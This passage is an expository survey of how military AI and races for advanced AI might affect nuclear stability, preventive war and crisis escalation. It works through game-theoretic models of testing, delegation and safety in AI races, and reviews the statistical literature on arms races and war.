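Small arsenals are much easier to eliminate. If B has only ten launchers, a 0.90 chance of destroying each gives A a 35% chance of destroying them all. Against a hundred launchers, A would need about a 0.99 chance against each for similar odds. Schelling noted that thinking about surprise attack can reverse the usual advice on disarmament, such as limiting missile numbers. If A's chance against each launcher is 0.99, cutting B's force from 100 launchers to 50 raises the chance of total loss from 37% to 61%, while doubling it to 200 lowers that chance to 13%. B therefore has a defensive reason to build more launchers, but A will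 see a build-up.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that each launcher's fate is independent. Suppose A uses one program to recognise every launcher, and B has a 10% chance of having found a camouflage that fools it completely. If the attack otherwise succeeds, each launcher still has a 0.90 chance of being destroyed, and the average number of survivors is still 10. But there is now a 90% chance that none survive and a 10% chance that all do. For the same average, shared software makes both total success and total failure more likely. A could not easily tell in advance which kind of attack it was planning, because B would not reveal its camouflage until it was needed.

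Launchers also move while weapons are on their way. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) treats this as a central reason that counterforce is weak. A truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 20 kilometres after twenty minutes. Even if detection were perfect and the launchers stayed put, weapons could fail. If each weapon had an independent one-in-twenty chance of failing, firing one at each of the 100 launchers would have a 0.6% chance of destroying them all. Firing two at each would raise that chance to 78%.

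B can also protect its force with decoys or submarines. If B parks 400 convincing decoys among its 100 launchers and A can hit only 200 targets, about 60 real launchers survive even when A's weapons almost never miss. Four submarines that each have an even chance of escaping would cut A's chance of destroying B's entire force from 37% to about 2%.

### Whether AI could find everything

The worry that technology is exposing nuclear forces to attack is older than the current interest in AI. *The New Era of Counterforce*, by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, discussed it in 2017. The recent debate is about how much AI adds to the risk, and much of it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

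In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably disarm a nuclear state. A disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right at the same time, and nobody could rehearse it against a real enemy. A computer could simulate the attack, but its estimate of success would rest on assumptions nobody could check. Fearon therefore doubts that leaders could ever be confident in the result.

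Fearon also draws on Edward Geist, who wrote a 2018 RAND paper with Andrew Lohn on how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war. In a later book, Geist argued that combining the sensor data needed for a perfect first strike may be beyond any computer, because the problem grows too quickly and too much of the information is missing. A defender can make the problem harder by adding decoys. Other measures need no advanced technology. If a general picks a route by tossing coins in private, no machine can predict it before the order goes out. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, Russia could keep its missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could keep some in Lake Superior.

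Fearon points out that a cyberattack on B's communications would stop a launch only for a while, so A would still have to destroy the weapons. B could respond by disconnecting its nuclear networks from others more thoroughly. Missile defence is harder still, since the defender would have to stop large numbers of manoeuvring weapons mixed with decoys, and nuclear bombs don't have to arrive by missile.

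Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less confident about these limits. They say that people guessing whether a machine far cleverer than themselves could disarm a nuclear state are like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against certainty, but planners cannot calculate anything from it. Fearon's complaint about such arguments is that if AGI can do anything physics allows, no policy can protect against it. The limits he describes are more useful for systems that armed forces might field in the next few years.

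His argument also shows only that A is unlikely to become confident of destroying everything. The threshold model requires much less, because F falls whenever A expects fewer survivors. Fearon accepts this, and thinks that a premeditated attack out of the blue is unlikely and that the larger danger is a crisis in which each side fears the other's first strike. Rendall and colleagues add that mistaken fears of a first strike could still make states quick to fire.

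The countermeasures have their own dangers. Fearon suggests that a state facing near-perfect missile defences might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities in peacetime. A state that feared interference with its missiles might program them before launch and cut off all later contact, which would prevent it from correcting a mistake. Both steps would restore B's ability to retaliate, but they would leave A's population living beside hidden bombs or within range of missiles that nobody could recall.

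AI might affect a conventional war sooner than a nuclear one. Fearon expects better targeting to help defenders more than attackers overall, since attackers have to cross open ground. But he thinks it could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. If both sides could break into each other's military networks, neither could be sure that its own plans would work. He thinks this might make both a little less willing to start a war.

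### Better warning and fewer false fears

In the models so far, leaders guess the chance of attack. Better information would change their guess, which is the main reason to think that military AI might make a crisis safer.

Suppose B's leaders think there is a 1% chance that A will attack today. Their warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of quiet days. If it sounds an alarm, the chance that an attack is under way rises to 50%, because real and false alarms are equally common. Whether the alarm starts a war then depends on B's threshold for striking. B waits if the threshold is 60% and fires if it is 20%.

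Now suppose B has a second system that is just as accurate and uses different sensors. If the second system stays silent, the chance of attack falls from 50% back to 1%, and B can wait even with the lower threshold. If both sound an alarm, the chance rises to 99%. With only one system, silence lowers the chance from the original 1% to about 0.01%, so good warning can reassure leaders as well as alarm them.

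A second alarm is much stronger evidence of an attack if the two systems fail for different reasons. If engineers trained both on the same simulated attacks, a cloud pattern missing from the simulations might fool both. The second alarm would then add little information, even though it would seem to confirm the first.

Faster detection would calm a crisis only if leaders used the extra minutes to check the warning, but they could also use that time to plan a faster launch.

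Schelling observed that a warning system can mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or an attacking plane for a seagull. For the same money, making one error rarer usually makes the other more common. Better algorithms could reduce both, but someone still has to choose how sensitive the system should be. A government that fears losing its whole force in one strike will tend to accept more false alarms. So if A's targeting software makes B fear such a strike, B may make its warning system more sensitive, which would make an accidental war more likely.

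How much people trust the system also matters. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes users trusting a new technology too much at first and then too little. Overconfident leaders might believe that AI gives them a surveillance advantage and take more chances in a crisis. Once accidents have made them wary, they might ignore a correct message that an alarm is false. He suggests that training and experience eventually bring trust into line with performance, though in a crisis between two states this would have to happen on both sides.

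Sarah Kreps argues in the opening essay of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that uncertainty about rivals' capabilities and intentions is more destabilising than the capabilities themselves, so the long period before AGI arrives is more dangerous than its arrival. Once it arrives, governments could use it to forecast how a blockade or sanctions might lead to war, and how a rival would interpret each step. If several governments ran such simulations and their forecasts roughly agreed, they would have a common basis for diplomacy.

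This would help most in crises that neither side wants. But if A's machine forecast that A was not about to attack, B's leaders would have little reason to believe it, and their own machine would have only the information their spies had collected. Kreps admits that a state hoping for an advantage in a crisis may be tempted to keep secrets, and that AI could amplify mistakes if governments treated its answers as neutral truth. Her argument assumes enough openness for rivals to follow each other's progress, for instance through published tests and the size of their computing facilities. Such evidence would reveal little about whether a particular program can find missile trucks.

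Better intelligence can also be one-sided. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its forces. Both governments could then believe they had a good chance of winning, the attacker because of the cyberattack and the target because it hadn't noticed it.

### Why a declining state might attack early

A state can also attack because it fears what its rival will be able to do in several years. Fearon and another political scientist, Robert Powell, explained how rational governments can fight such a preventive war, even though a deal would spare both of them the losses of fighting.

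Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 1 in each of five periods. A war now would decide who holds it for all five and would cost each side 0.1. A has a 50% chance of winning now but will have only a 20% chance from the next period on. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.1, or 2.4, to A.

If A waits, the most it can get in the first period is the whole territory, worth 1. After that, B has to offer A only as much as A could expect from fighting over the four remaining periods, which is 0.2 × 4 − 0.1, or 0.7. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.7, and A attacks. Both sides would do better to split the territory evenly for all five periods, which would give each 2.5. B would promise this today, but A's leaders know that in the second period B would be strong enough to take more.

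A smaller decline doesn't have this effect. If A's chance of winning will fall only to 40%, waiting can be worth 1 + 0.4 × 4 − 0.1 = 2.5, so B can offer enough in the first period to keep the peace. The dividing line is a fall to 37.5%.

Making war somewhat more harmful to both sides does not persuade A to wait. If each side loses 0.5 by fighting, war now is worth 2.0 to A, but waiting is worth only 1.3, because the greater harm also weakens A's later threats. A prefers to wait only once its loss from fighting exceeds 1.5, when war is worse for A than holding the territory for one period and then losing all of it. Each side would lose far more than this in a nuclear war, but an attacker that wrecked a data centre with a computer virus would lose very little.

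### Fears of a lasting lead in AI

Some writers believe that the first country to build AGI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, or enough superiority to dominate the world. One reason is that AI could help design better AI, so a small lead would grow quickly. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the risks of this belief, especially if the leading state can't credibly promise not to use its advantage. B has this problem in the territory example, because it can publish its intentions today, but a future government with much more power could ignore them.

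Whether a rival would attack depends on how far it expects to fall, and there are reasons to expect it to fall to nearer 40% than 20%. Spies could copy the leader's models. Fearon adds that a large economic or technological lead has limited military value against a state with nuclear weapons. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make an invasion by any great power extremely dangerous. If China or the United States fell behind in AI but kept its second-strike force, it could still resist threats to its vital interests. This depends on second-strike forces staying secure, so the dispute over whether mobile launchers and submarines will stay secure also bears on the risk of preventive war.

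Rendall and colleagues give other reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act. An attack on data centres might not stop the programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over computing that looks harmless. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and a state might accept a similar risk if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China and the United States could already fight over it.

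Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who writes on deterrence in the Kreps collection, cautions that China's leaders may not want to interrupt American progress. They might let American companies take the lead, steal what they can, and expect to put the technology to better use. An attack would destroy research that China hoped to copy. Mueller nevertheless thinks leaders' beliefs matter more than the true state of the technology. A government that wrongly expected its position to collapse would have the same reason to attack as one that was right.

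### Deterring a lead by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed using this danger to keep the peace. Rivals would deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that sought a decisive lead in AI.

The idea is similar to nuclear deterrence, but the threat has to work differently. Suppose A gains 10 if its project succeeds and loses 5 if B wrecks it. A does better to give up the project only if the chance of sabotage is above two-thirds. For sabotage to happen, B has to notice the project, decide to attack it, and succeed, so the threat can fail to deter A even when each step is fairly likely. If each step has a 90% chance, given the ones before it, the overall chance is 73% and A is deterred. At 80% per step, the overall chance is 51% and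 A goes ahead.

The first difficulty is detection, because progress in software is hard to see from outside. Kreps suggests that electricity use and chip tracking could reveal large projects. But they might not reveal a new method that needs less computing, or distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial one. If B set its threshold for suspicion low enough to catch every dangerous project, it would also threaten many harmless ones.

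B would also need to tell A which projects it would attack. Mueller notes that an explicit red line makes a threat more credible but lets a rival work safely right up to it. A vague one may discourage a rival from going near it, but the rival may also misjudge where it is. Leaders dislike committing themselves in advance, and both American and Russian leaders have failed to carry out such threats in the past decade. With AI, a red line set at a certain amount of computing might become meaningless after one improvement in software.

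Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the same collection, would tie the threat to agreed safety standards. Countries that complied would first penalize violators with trade restrictions and other measures, and threaten force only in extreme cases. He distinguishes this from a pre-emptive strike, which becomes more likely partly because no such standards exist. His approach would make the line clearer, but the rivals would first have to agree on the standards.

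Even a successful act of sabotage could lead to a larger war. Mueller's essay is mainly about preventing attacks on AI projects, and the measures he describes would weaken the deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want. A state could harden its data centres, hide them, place them near civilians so that an attack would look more outrageous, or spread its work among several sites and allies. These measures would reduce B's chance of success, and B might then turn from computer viruses to missiles or assassinations.

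A threat to retaliate in kind may not stop B either. Mueller compares a state losing the race to a chess player who would trade a rook for the opponent's queen. Such a state might accept the loss of its own laboratories if it could destroy better ones. Deterring it would require a threat of greater harm, which could start the war both sides wanted to avoid.

Covert attacks are even harder to deter. If B believes it can damage A's data centre without A ever finding out who did it, A's threats of retaliation won't affect B's decision. A may also blame the wrong country for an attack, or mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage. Even attacks that will probably fail are tempting when the attacker has little to lose by trying.

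Mueller's alternative to threats is to make waiting more attractive, for instance by sharing technology or allowing some transparency. In the territory example, this would mean convincing A that its chance of winning will fall only to 40%, not to 20%. Sharing technology could directly limit the fall by narrowing the technological gap. Transparency is riskier for the state that offers it, because inspectors who can confirm what a data centre is doing will also learn where it is and how to disable it.

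## Models of haste: giving up testing and human control for speed

A leader with a few minutes to judge an alarm depends on choices that officials made years earlier about how much to test the software before fielding it and which decisions to delegate from people to the software. A rival's progress can push officials to test less, so that a system enters service sooner, and to delegate more, so that it acts sooner once in service. Each choice makes the other riskier, since a fault that testing missed does more harm when nobody has to approve what the machine does.

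### A game about testing

A and B are each about to field an autonomous patrol boat. An accident would cost each side 50, whoever's boat failed, because it might start a fight. Full testing leaves a 1% chance that a boat causes an accident, and cut testing leaves 5%. A side that fields its boat first gains 3, and the other side loses 3. Adding the risks from both boats gives A these results:

| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
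|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | −1 | −6 |
| A cuts testing | 0 | −5 |

A does better by cutting, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both cut, and each gets −5, when each would have got −1 if neither had cut. Neither boat arrives first, so neither side gains the advantage it sought by rushing.

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a risk externality. When A cuts its tests, it raises the chance of an accident by four percentage points, which lowers A's and B's expected payoffs by 2 each. A compares only its own loss with the 3 it hopes to gain. If it also counted B's loss, the total of 4 would outweigh the gain and A would test.

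The result changes if accidents are bad enough. If an accident would mean a loss of more than 75 for each side, those four percentage points of risk make A lose more than 3 on average, so A does better to test even if B cuts testing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to superintelligence. Its model assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing and none from a complete pause. Since a loss of control would threaten both the developer and its rival, self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium.

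### Why armed forces might test anyway

A common objection is that armed forces want weapons that work. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) accepts that they have strong institutional reasons to field reliable systems. They often make equipment tougher than its commercial equivalent, even when the result is heavier or harder to use.

In the testing game, the objection amounts to a claim that the owner loses more than 50 from a failure. A boat that breaks down in battle may lose the battle. If a failure makes the owner lose 80 and the rival 50, the owner tests, because it considers only its own loss. The objection is therefore convincing for a targeting program that might hit the owner's own troops, but weaker for a boat whose most likely victims are foreign sailors.

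The threshold of 75 also doubles, to 150, if fielding first is worth 6 instead of 3. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Horowitz and Scharre, argues that the pressure to hurry is greatest just before and during wars, and suggests that this pressure helped bring poison gas into the First World War sooner.

Testing that finds fewer faults has the same effect. If full testing lowers the risk only from 5% to 3%, the threshold is again 150. This is a concern with machine learning, which can fail in ways that older test methods weren't designed to find. Scharre cites a 2019 RAND assessment that the Pentagon's methods were "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI applications were safe.

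Officials may also underestimate the risk they are taking, because pressure can make an organisation too optimistic. If managers believe that reduced testing leaves a 2% risk when it leaves 5%, they will test only if their loss from an accident would exceed 300. Scharre's example is the V-22 aircraft, whose managers ran 33 of 103 planned tests of an airflow problem that later caused a fatal crash, though they were trying to meet a funding deadline rather than beat a rival. Slow procurement does not prevent haste either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from conception to operational use, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

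A's beliefs about B can also matter. Suppose that being first is worth only 1, being second is worth −5, and an accident is still worth −50. A now prefers to test if B tests and to cut testing if B does, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. A will test only if it is more than 75% confident that B will. It would therefore test at 80% confidence and cut testing at 70%, even if B's plans were the same in both cases. This is why Scharre advises governments not to announce an "AI arms race". American officials have not always followed such advice. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, reports that the Secretary of War called for AI adoption at "wartime speed".

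### What rivals know about each other

More elaborate models let each side choose any level of safety, and compare what happens when rivals know more or less about each other. The earliest of the main ones, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), describes hypothetical teams racing to build the first AI.

Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and its score is its skill minus its safety. The team with the highest score always wins. If the winner chose a safety of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a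 disaster.

For two teams, the published formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum skill (μ) | Teams know nobody's skill | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A larger μ makes the race safer because skill then matters more than skipping precautions. Lower enmity between teams also makes it safer. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know their own skill, because a team then can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race or only add risk to a race it was already winning.

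When each team knows only its own skill, weak teams take risks because they have little chance of winning otherwise. A disaster then requires a weak winner, so both teams must be weak. When each team also knows its rival's skill, the danger comes from close races. The leader's safety level equals the gap in skill divided by the enmity between the teams. With an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 if the gap is 0.2, and 0.9 if the gap is 0.9.

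More competitors usually increase the risk. With an enmity of 1, a maximum skill of 2 and no information about skill, two teams take no risk, but five teams run a 60% risk. When teams know only their own skill, extra teams can reduce the risk if the maximum skill is large, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced the certain winner with a probable one. Their model has two states and a new military technology that could cause a disaster for everyone. State A wins with probability

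1 / (1 + e^(−m × A's lead)),

where e is now the mathematical constant, the lead is the difference in scores, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2, A has a 55% chance of winning if m is 1 and an 88% chance if m is 10. When luck decides most of the outcome, cutting corners buys little, so both states are careful. Risk generally rises as m rises.

Whether secrecy is safer therefore depends on m. When m is low, letting both states see each other's capabilities is safer than letting each see only its own, because a state that is clearly behind stops taking risks to catch up. When m is high, openness can be more dangerous, because two states that discover they are close will sacrifice safety to get ahead. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness becomes the more dangerous option at m = 6. But the difference can be small. With the same enmity and range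 of skill, the risks with and without openness are almost equal, at just under 50%, once the better performer always wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the role of m with the atomic bomb. While it was unclear whether a bomb could be built, scientists in several countries still published important results on nuclear fission. As success began to look more likely, American scientists began to conceal their work and skip checks. The case fits the model, but it was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't test the theory.

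### Laggards who can wait

In both of those models, a state chooses its level of safety once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, adds the option of waiting. States gradually learn more about a technology, and in each period they can field the most powerful version they can build, field a weaker version they understand better, or wait. This makes the lagging state especially important.

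A simplified example shows why. B is behind and has a 10% chance of winning if it waits. If it fields an unproven system now, it has a 30% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Let winning be worth 0, a disaster −1, and losing −0.3. Waiting is then worth −0.27 and rushing −0.28, so B waits. If B hates its rival enough that losing is worth −0.9, waiting is worth −0.81 and rushing −0.64, so B rushes. If B were further behind, and rushing raised its chance of winning to only 15%, it would rush only if losing were worth less than about −0.67.

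The most dangerous lagging state is therefore a capable one that badly wants to win. If it caught up, it might take fewer risks, since it could then get the same performance from a version of its AI that it understood better. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the most dangerous race is a close one between states that know each other's skill. The models differ partly because a state that can wait and learn has something to lose by taking a risk now. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often.

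In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) suggest a bargain in which the lagging state gives up the risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize is large, the bargain works only for certain sizes of the gap between the two states.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns that safety research can make a state less safe. For example, a state might field a cautious version of a system, with a 5% risk of disaster, because the powerful version's 25% risk is too high. If research cuts the powerful version's risk to 15%, the state may switch to it, which triples the risk it runs. But if enmity was so high that the state was already fielding the powerful version, the same research lowers its risk from 25% to 15%, so the warning applies least to the bitterest rivals.

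### From races for advanced AI to weapons

These models were built for races to a single powerful technology, with advanced AI as the main example. Armstrong and colleagues thought theirs could extend to other races, and the two later models explicitly include military technology. But in all of them the race ends when somebody wins, whereas rival armed forces field one system after another without a permanent winner.

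A state also gains less from winning a race to build a single weapon. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect even bitter rivals to cut few corners on the next fighter jet or tank, because coming second would leave a state only slightly worse off than coming first. Much military AI is a similar improvement to existing equipment. The high risks in the models are more relevant to systems that leaders believe could decide a war, such as software that finds a rival's missile trucks.

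With weapons, however, the loser usually fields its system too, so its safety also affects the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that both states then invest less in safety, because each gets less of the benefit of its own care. In the version of their model without information, with enmity at 0.9, safety is 45% lower when both states' choices count equally than when only the winner's count.

A disaster may not harm both states equally. *Safety Not Guaranteed* tested a version of its model in which a disaster mainly harms the state that caused it, and the main results held. But in that version, states no longer had one of their motives for haste, which was to finish the race before a rival caused an accident.

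The models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues also subtract safety from performance, which implies that testing makes a product worse. This assumption suits weapons badly. Testing often improves a weapon, because a fault that would kill a bystander may also make the weapon miss its target. The trade-off is between fielding a good weapon later and fielding one of doubtful quality now.

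Since the competition continues, a state could in principle respond to its rival's cut in testing by cutting its own, and Jervis thought that repeated interactions of this kind made cooperation possible. But states test in secret, so one may not learn that its rival has cut testing until something goes wrong.

### How delegation spreads

Even a thoroughly tested system poses a second problem, which is whether people have time to supervise it. Suppose B would have ten minutes' warning of an attack. Its staff need six minutes to work out what is happening, and carrying out an order takes two. That leaves two minutes for B's leaders to decide. The table follows what happens as both sides speed up:

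| Stage | Warning | Assessment | Carrying out the order | Left for leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 min | 6 min | 2 min | 2 min |
| A learns to attack faster | 5 min | 6 min | 2 min | none (3 min too late) |
| B automates its assessment | 5 min | 1 min | 2 min | 2 min |
| A speeds up again | 3 min | 1 min | 2 min | none |

Automation gives B's leaders their two minutes back. But software that assesses A's attack in one minute can also help B plan an attack of its own, which shortens A's warning time. A responds by automating more, which shortens B's time again. By the last row, B has only the decision itself left to automate.

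Either side may hand decisions to machines without believing that they have better judgement. If officers decide correctly 95% of the time but finish in time in only 40% of attacks, they produce a correct and timely decision in only 38% of attacks. Software that is right 80% of the time and never late would be the better choice. If a slower rival let the officers finish in time in 90% of attacks, their figure would rise to about 86%, and it would be better to keep them. Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if a rival's machines could decide faster, "even if they're bad". Scharre calls this competition an "arms race in speed". Some Chinese writers call the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar".

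The spiral has physical limits. Software can speed up a decision, but a drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour still needs twenty minutes to cover 50 kilometres. Once planning takes seconds, further automation saves almost no time. Cyber operations involve no travel, so their minimum time is much shorter. Commanders also value control over their own forces, as Scharre points out, and this gives them a reason to stop before the last row.

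According to NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz warned that fighting at machine speed could help a country win faster but also lose faster. The prospect of losing within hours makes a government more willing to strike first, in the way Ellsberg described.

### Systems that nobody could test together

A can test its boats only against its own boats or a guess at B's, because B keeps its real software secret and may change it at any time. Horowitz and Scharre warn that competing autonomous systems could therefore interact in ways that neither side expected.

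Even simple rules can make a clash escalate. Suppose A's boats answer any hostile act with one 1.2 times as forceful, and B's answer with one 0.9 times as forceful. Each full exchange multiplies the force by 1.2 × 0.9, or 1.08, even though B's engineers would see their program as calming. At one exchange a second, the force would grow a hundredfold in a minute, if the weapons allowed it. If B had kept an earlier version of its program that answered with 0.8 times the force, each exchange would have multiplied the force by 0.96, and the clash would have died out. As in Richardson's equations, whether the clash grows depends on the product of the two reactions, and neither side knows both numbers.

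In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre compared such a "flash war" to the sudden crashes that automated trading has caused on stock markets. Regulators can halt trading when prices move too fast, but no authority can force two states to pause.

A could protect itself by setting an absolute limit on the force its boats may use without permission. This would stop A's part in the spiral whatever B's program did, though a rival that discovered the limit could exploit it. *AI and Autonomy in War*, from the American research organisation CNA, argues more broadly that critics ignore the larger process within which armed forces use weapons, and that the commonly feared problems pose little risk. However, it measures risk by outcomes such as civilian casualties and attacks on friendly troops. A system could do well on both and still fire on a rival's ship during a crisis.

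People also handle vague orders differently from machines. In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre gave the example of a commander told to defend a territorial claim without starting a war. They argued that a person understands such an order, but a machine would follow its programming even when the programming no longer made sense. Language models have since become much better at interpreting loosely worded instructions. It is less clear whether they would do so reliably while an enemy was trying to mislead them, and simpler autonomous weapons still follow fixed rules.

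A drone that has lost contact with its base can't receive news of a ceasefire. Armies had this problem long before computers. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans after negotiators had signed a peace treaty. A drone's loss of contact might wreck a truce, because the other side would see only that the attacks had continued.

### Automation as a commitment to retaliate

Delegating retaliation to a machine can also serve as a threat. If B's leaders might lose their nerve after an attack, A may be tempted to attack. B can remove that doubt with a machine that retaliates automatically, much as a driver in a game of Chicken can lock the steering wheel in view of the other driver.

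The threat of automatic retaliation carries a risk of accidental war. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that A will make a limited attack that does B 100 units of damage, and that automatic retaliation would deter it completely. The machine then prevents an average of 3 units of damage a year. If a false alarm could set it off and start a war that does B 1,000 units of damage, the machine does more harm than good once the chance of such a war is above 0.3% a year, or about once in 330 years. No test could establish that a new system was that reliable.

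A also has to believe that B's machine will retaliate, and it can't see the code. B might be bluffing, with a hidden switch that lets its leaders stop the retaliation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes how President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. He kept the decision secret, so it could speed up a response but not deter an invasion, because delegation only deters an enemy that knows about it. But if both sides commit themselves openly, a single mistake may leave neither able to back down, which Horowitz and Scharre describe as leaders tying their own hands.

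### When autonomy buys time

The same technology can give leaders longer to think. In the first row of the delegation table, B has ten minutes' warning and its leaders have two minutes to decide. If B automates its assessment and A does not attack any faster, B's leaders have seven minutes, which they can use to call A or wait for a second sensor. If A responds by speeding up its attack, they could lose the added time.

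The effect also depends on which task B automates. Armed forces already let machines shoot down incoming missiles near ships and bases, because people react too slowly. Such a defence can reduce the need to delegate other decisions to machines. If B expects to survive the first attack, its leaders can wait and decide for themselves afterwards whether to retaliate.

Drones may also calm a confrontation because a government that loses one has no dead crew to avenge and can let the matter drop more easily, an idea researchers have examined in experiments. But Horowitz and Scharre note that leaders who believe fewer lives are at risk may take more chances. If a state sends 10 crewed patrols a year, loses one in twenty and retaliates for half of its losses, it retaliates on average once every four years. If it sends 100 drones, loses one in ten and retaliates for only 2% of the losses, it retaliates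 on average once every five years. If it retaliated for 3%, it would do so more often than with crewed patrols.

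## The historical record of arms races and war

Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary in 1914, later wrote that the growth of armaments in Europe, and the fear it caused, had made the First World War inevitable. Richardson's equations express a similar view mathematically, but they describe only how arms grow, not how a war begins. Since the 1970s, political scientists have tested Grey's claim by counting how often arms races ended in war. Historians have looked for evidence that one side's build-up caused the other's.

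### Counting the disputes that became wars

*Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers to see which had escalated to war. Wallace estimated how fast each power's military spending was rising before the dispute, using a fitted curve to smooth out unusual years. He then multiplied the two powers' growth rates, so that the result would be high only if both had been arming quickly at the same time. According to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, he regarded growth of 4 to 5% a year as normal and growth above 10% as typical of an arms race.

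Twenty-three of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71. Wallace concluded that arms races were at least an early warning of war and might well help cause it.

Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, challenged how Wallace had coded his cases. Wallace had split each world war into many separate wars between pairs of states, and these pairs supplied most of his evidence. His index multiplied the two states' rates of spending growth, so it could also mistake a build-up by one side for a race. Growth of 40% in one state and 4% in the other gives 160, which is higher than the 144 for two states that both grow by 12%. When Diehl reanalysed the disputes of 1816 to 1970 with his own measure, the difference between disputes with and without arms races shrank so much that it could have been due to chance.

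Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the argument by running the test with several measures of arms races and several lists of disputes. The link between arming and war was positive and statistically significant in every version, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. The third row of the table shows one version that uses Diehl's measure.

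| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample (1997) | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

In Sample's data, disputes that followed an arms race were about three times as likely to become wars as other disputes. But nearly three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race ended without war, and more than half of the wars did not follow one. Even the studies that support Grey do not justify his word "inevitable".

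### Rivals who expect to fight

All three studies cover only states already in a dispute, so they can't detect disputes that arming prevented. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals race and another 100 don't. Racing makes most of the first group more cautious, so only 10 pairs have a dispute, and 4 of those disputes become wars. In the second group, 50 pairs have a dispute, and 5 of those become wars. The pairs that raced fought fewer wars, but a researcher who looks only at disputes will find that 40% escalate after a race and 10% escalate otherwise, and will conclude that races are dangerous.

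*Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) identified arms races among rival states from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. Rivals that raced had more disputes and more wars than those that did not, the opposite of what we would expect if arming deterred them. This is the best statistical evidence against the idea that mutual build-ups keep the peace, although the period contains no full-scale war between two nuclear-armed states.

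A second problem is that states arm because they expect a war. Suppose that 100 pairs of states are bitter enemies with a 30% chance of war, that 1,000 other pairs have a 2% chance, and that arming has no effect on either. If 80 of the bitter enemies and 50 of the other pairs arm, there will be about 25 wars among the 130 pairs that armed and 25 among the 970 that didn't. The rates are 19% and 3%, even though arming caused none of the wars.

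Maiolo (2021) describes scholars who saw arms races as symptoms of the political disputes that caused the wars. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers should stop asking whether arms races and wars go together and find out whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler and colleagues tried to do so with a statistical model that treats the start of a dispute and its growth into war as separate steps, and they still found a link. But such a model can correct only for hostility that researchers can measure, and private expectations of war are hard to measure. Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl (2011), in *Just Part of the Game?*, found that arms races were most dangerous in rivalries that had already lasted a long time.

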